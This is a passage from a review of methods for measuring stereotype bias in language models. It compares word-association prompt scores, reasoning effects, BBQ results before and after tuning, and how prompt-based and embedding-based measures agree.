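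One of Bai and colleagues' examples does not match their formula. In it, "Julia" gets three of seven family words and "Ben" gets six of seven career words. They divide by the length of each word list and calculate 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. Their formula instead divides by how often the model used each name, which gives 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35. The two methods agree when the model uses both names equally often, but anyone repeating the test should state which one they used.

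The score also differs from an effect size because it depends only on which name the model writes, not on how strongly the model prefers that name. A model that slightly prefers "Ben" for every career word and "Julia" for every family word, and always writes the likelier name, gets the maximum score of 1.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models trained to follow instructions for 21 stereotypes. The supplement to *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* lists the scores. The table shows the scores for four of the stereotypes from the main run in spring 2024.

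| Model | The words "black" and "white", good and bad words | Black and white people's surnames, good and bad words | Gender and career | Gender and science | Average of all 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.81 | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.00 | −0.29 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.00 | −0.19 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
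| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 0.44 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

The race effect here is very strong with "black" and "white" and absent with names, whereas in the five contextual models it appeared with names and mostly vanished with group terms. Neither of the new results is easy to interpret, because "black" and "white" are also colours with good and bad connotations, and surnames such as "Johnson" and "Miller" are weak signals of race.

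The larger models have higher average scores. Bai and colleagues suggest that these models may retain more of what alignment training removes from smaller ones. A simpler possibility is that small models do the task badly. A model that writes names nearly at random will score close to zero whatever it has learned.

A harmless control, such as flowers and insects, would help to distinguish these explanations, but the test doesn't include one. The nearest equivalent compares healthy and unhealthy foods. GPT-4 scores 0.50 on it, while Claude 3 Opus scores −0.22, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Even the largest models therefore don't reliably give the expected answer on a question that has little to do with prejudice.

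Bai and colleagues report biases for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, but only 15 were consistent in the main run. They had also tested GPT-4 in a pilot a few months earlier, and its scores across all 21 stereotypes changed by an average of 0.29 between the two runs. The score for Hispanic names fell from 0.89 to zero. OpenAI may have updated the model between the runs, and Bai and colleagues do not explain the change in their supplement.

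GPT-4's score of exactly −1 for Arab and Muslim names in the main run looks like an error. The score did not vary over 50 repetitions, yet three other versions of the prompt gave 0.21, 0.12 and 0.16. A fault in processing the answers seems more likely than a perfect reversal of the stereotype.

Scores from prompted models depend on word choice as much as scores from vectors do. When Bai and colleagues added synonyms to the word lists, GPT-4's score for gender and career fell from 0.76 to 0.17. Llama 2 Chat 70B's score for the same stereotype ranged from −0.02 to 0.65 depending on the version of the prompt.

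### Do prompts and vectors agree?

To compare the two methods, Bai and colleagues ran an association test on OpenAI's embedding models using the words from GPT-4's prompts. The scores from single prompts correlated at only 0.36 with GPT-4's answers. Averaging over the prompts for each stereotype raised the correlation to 0.72. With 21 stereotypes, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.88, so the methods agree moderately well about which stereotypes are strongest.

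A smaller follow-up compared the two embedding models with each other. The small and large versions' scores, averaged by stereotype, correlated at 0.68, no higher than the correlation between the large version's scores and GPT-4's answers (0.73). Part of the disagreement between prompt and vector results may therefore be noise in the vector scores.

GPT-4's vectors are not public, so this comparison uses two different systems. Llama 3 8B allows a cleaner comparison because researchers can get both vectors and answers from it. With vectors from its last layer, the correlation by stereotype was weak and not significant (the supplement reports it as 0.13 in one place and 0.30 in another). With vectors from layer 13 of 32, the correlation was 0.73.

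This fits the earlier evidence from GPT-2, whose middle layers matched human pleasantness ratings best. But layer 13 was selected as the best of 32 layers on the same data, so its correlation is probably somewhat too high. A researcher who tested only the last layer would have concluded that Llama 3's vectors and answers are only weakly related.

GPT-4's answers also predicted its decisions better than the embedding scores did. In the decision task, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of Ben and Julia and then chose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which one on management. But the comparison favours the prompt test, because GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so its word pairs were already in the text when it made the decision. Bai and colleagues call the link mainly a sanity check, since the decisions use the same groups and attribute words.

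### Reasoning changes the score

Many newer models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the Word Association Test with and without this reasoning. They tested the 15 stereotypes that had been consistent in the earlier study, running each one 50 times.

| Family | Models compared | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
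|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | Opus 4.1, setting off and on | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Flash, setting off and on | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 3.3 70B, with and without a prompt to reason | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Only the drops for GPT and Claude are significant. The GPT result is hard to interpret because GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models, and differences in training could explain the gap. The Claude result is the best evidence because the same model, with the same weights, scores 0.59 with the setting off and 0.18 with it on. The lower score therefore cannot mean that the model has unlearned the associations.

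Telling GPT-4 to treat people from all groups equally had a similar effect, lowering its average score from 0.40 to 0.24 in tests by Bai and colleagues. The Word Association Test therefore measures how a model answers under particular settings, and researchers need to report those settings as they report the layer for a vector test.

Apsel and Jones expected reasoning to weaken all associations of this kind. They tested this with neutral words that usually appear in good or bad contexts, such as "restore" and "cause". Reasoning did not reduce these associations, so its effect seems specific to social stereotypes. The reasoning steps may trigger behavior the model learned in alignment training, which would also help explain why the effect differs between developers.

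The study also allows a rough comparison between releases. The averages below cover the same 15 stereotypes. The earlier figures were calculated from the supplement's scores, and the later ones were measured without reasoning.

| Family | Earlier model | Score | Later model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 |
| GPT | GPT-4 | 0.55 | GPT-4.1 | 0.41 |
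| Llama | Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.34 | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 |

The score stayed the same in one family, fell in another and rose in the third. Changes of 0.12 or 0.14 are smaller than the average change in a single GPT-4 score between two runs, though an average over 15 stereotypes should be steadier than one score. These figures give no sign that newer models are generally less biased on this test.

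### Thirty models in four families

*Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) compared 30 models from the Llama, Gemma, GPT and Gemini families, using question-answering tests instead of association tests. In one of these tests, the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a short text describes two people, and a question asks which of them did something. The possible answers are the two people and "unknown". In the ambiguous questions, the text does not contain the answer, so "unknown" is correct.

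The bias score for ambiguous questions is:

bias = 100 × (1 − share of "unknown" answers) × (2 × share of stereotyped answers among the rest − 1)

It runs from −100 to 100. The table gives the average for several models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.45 | 4.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | −4.78 | −0.66 |
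| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.59 | 1.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.95 | 15.71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −3.89 | 5.83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.36 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 | 72.43 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 mini | – | 0.21 |

A model's family predicts its score poorly. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same size and developer, but before tuning, one scores slightly against the stereotypes and the other clearly towards them. Tuning brings the scores of most of the larger models close to zero, but it makes two of the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, more stereotyped.

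A model can score near zero on BBQ and still strongly favour stereotyped answers when it doesn't answer "unknown". If it answers "unknown" 95 percent of the time and chooses the stereotyped person in 80 percent of its other answers, its score is 100 × 0.05 × 0.6, or 3. With the same 80 percent rate but no "unknown" answers, it would score 60. Jeong and colleagues found that much of the improvement after tuning came from more "unknown" answers. On a second test with only two possible answers, stereotyped preferences reappeared, especially in the smaller models. GPT-4o mini often answered "unknown" on BBQ but favoured women on the second test.

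They also measured how much tuning changes a model's internal vectors, using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another. A value of 1 means the arrangements match. Between the original and tuned versions of five models, corresponding layers averaged at least 0.94, so the vectors remain largely the same even though the tuned models answer differently.

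An association test might therefore give similar results before and after tuning, even where the answers look much fairer. This is only a reasonable guess, because CKA mostly reflects the directions in which vectors vary most, and a gender association could lie in one where they vary less. Running WEAT on both versions of Llama 3.1 8B would test it directly.

### When the model and the method both change

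GPT-2 shows what can go wrong when researchers compare results across generations. It had the lowest average of the four models in the original CEAT study. With word probabilities, the same model shows all ten expected associations, and on BBQ it has by far the highest bias score in the table above. (It also gets many unambiguous BBQ questions wrong, so part of that score may reflect trouble with the format.)

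Because *RPAM* applies one method to both GPT-2 and Mistral, its comparison shows no sharp change in the direction of the effects. If one team had tested GPT-2 with CEAT and another had tested Mistral with word probabilities, they would have concluded that bias had grown sharply between generations.

A result from a new model and a new method can still support an older finding if the effect has the same sign. Agreement makes it less likely that the first result came from a quirk of one method, and more likely that different models learn the same association from text. But the two results can't be compared to tell whether the bias has become stronger or weaker, because an effect size of 1.4 from vectors and a score of 0.76 from prompts are on different scales, and no formula converts one into the other.

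If an effect is missing when a new model is tested with a new method, either the model or the method could be the reason. The result cannot count as a failed replication until someone has run both methods on at least one shared model, where both should also pass a harmless control.

The gender-career association comes closest to meeting these conditions. *RPAM* used the original C6 names and attribute words and found a positive effect in GPT-2 and both Mistral models. In the prompt test, the effect is strong in GPT-4 and both Claude 3 models but close to zero in the Llama 2 models. Those low scores have no clear meaning yet, because nobody has shown that the Llama 2 models can do the sorting task with harmless words. Mistral-7B-Instruct would be a good model for comparing the methods, since researchers can read its vectors and word probabilities and also give it the prompt test.
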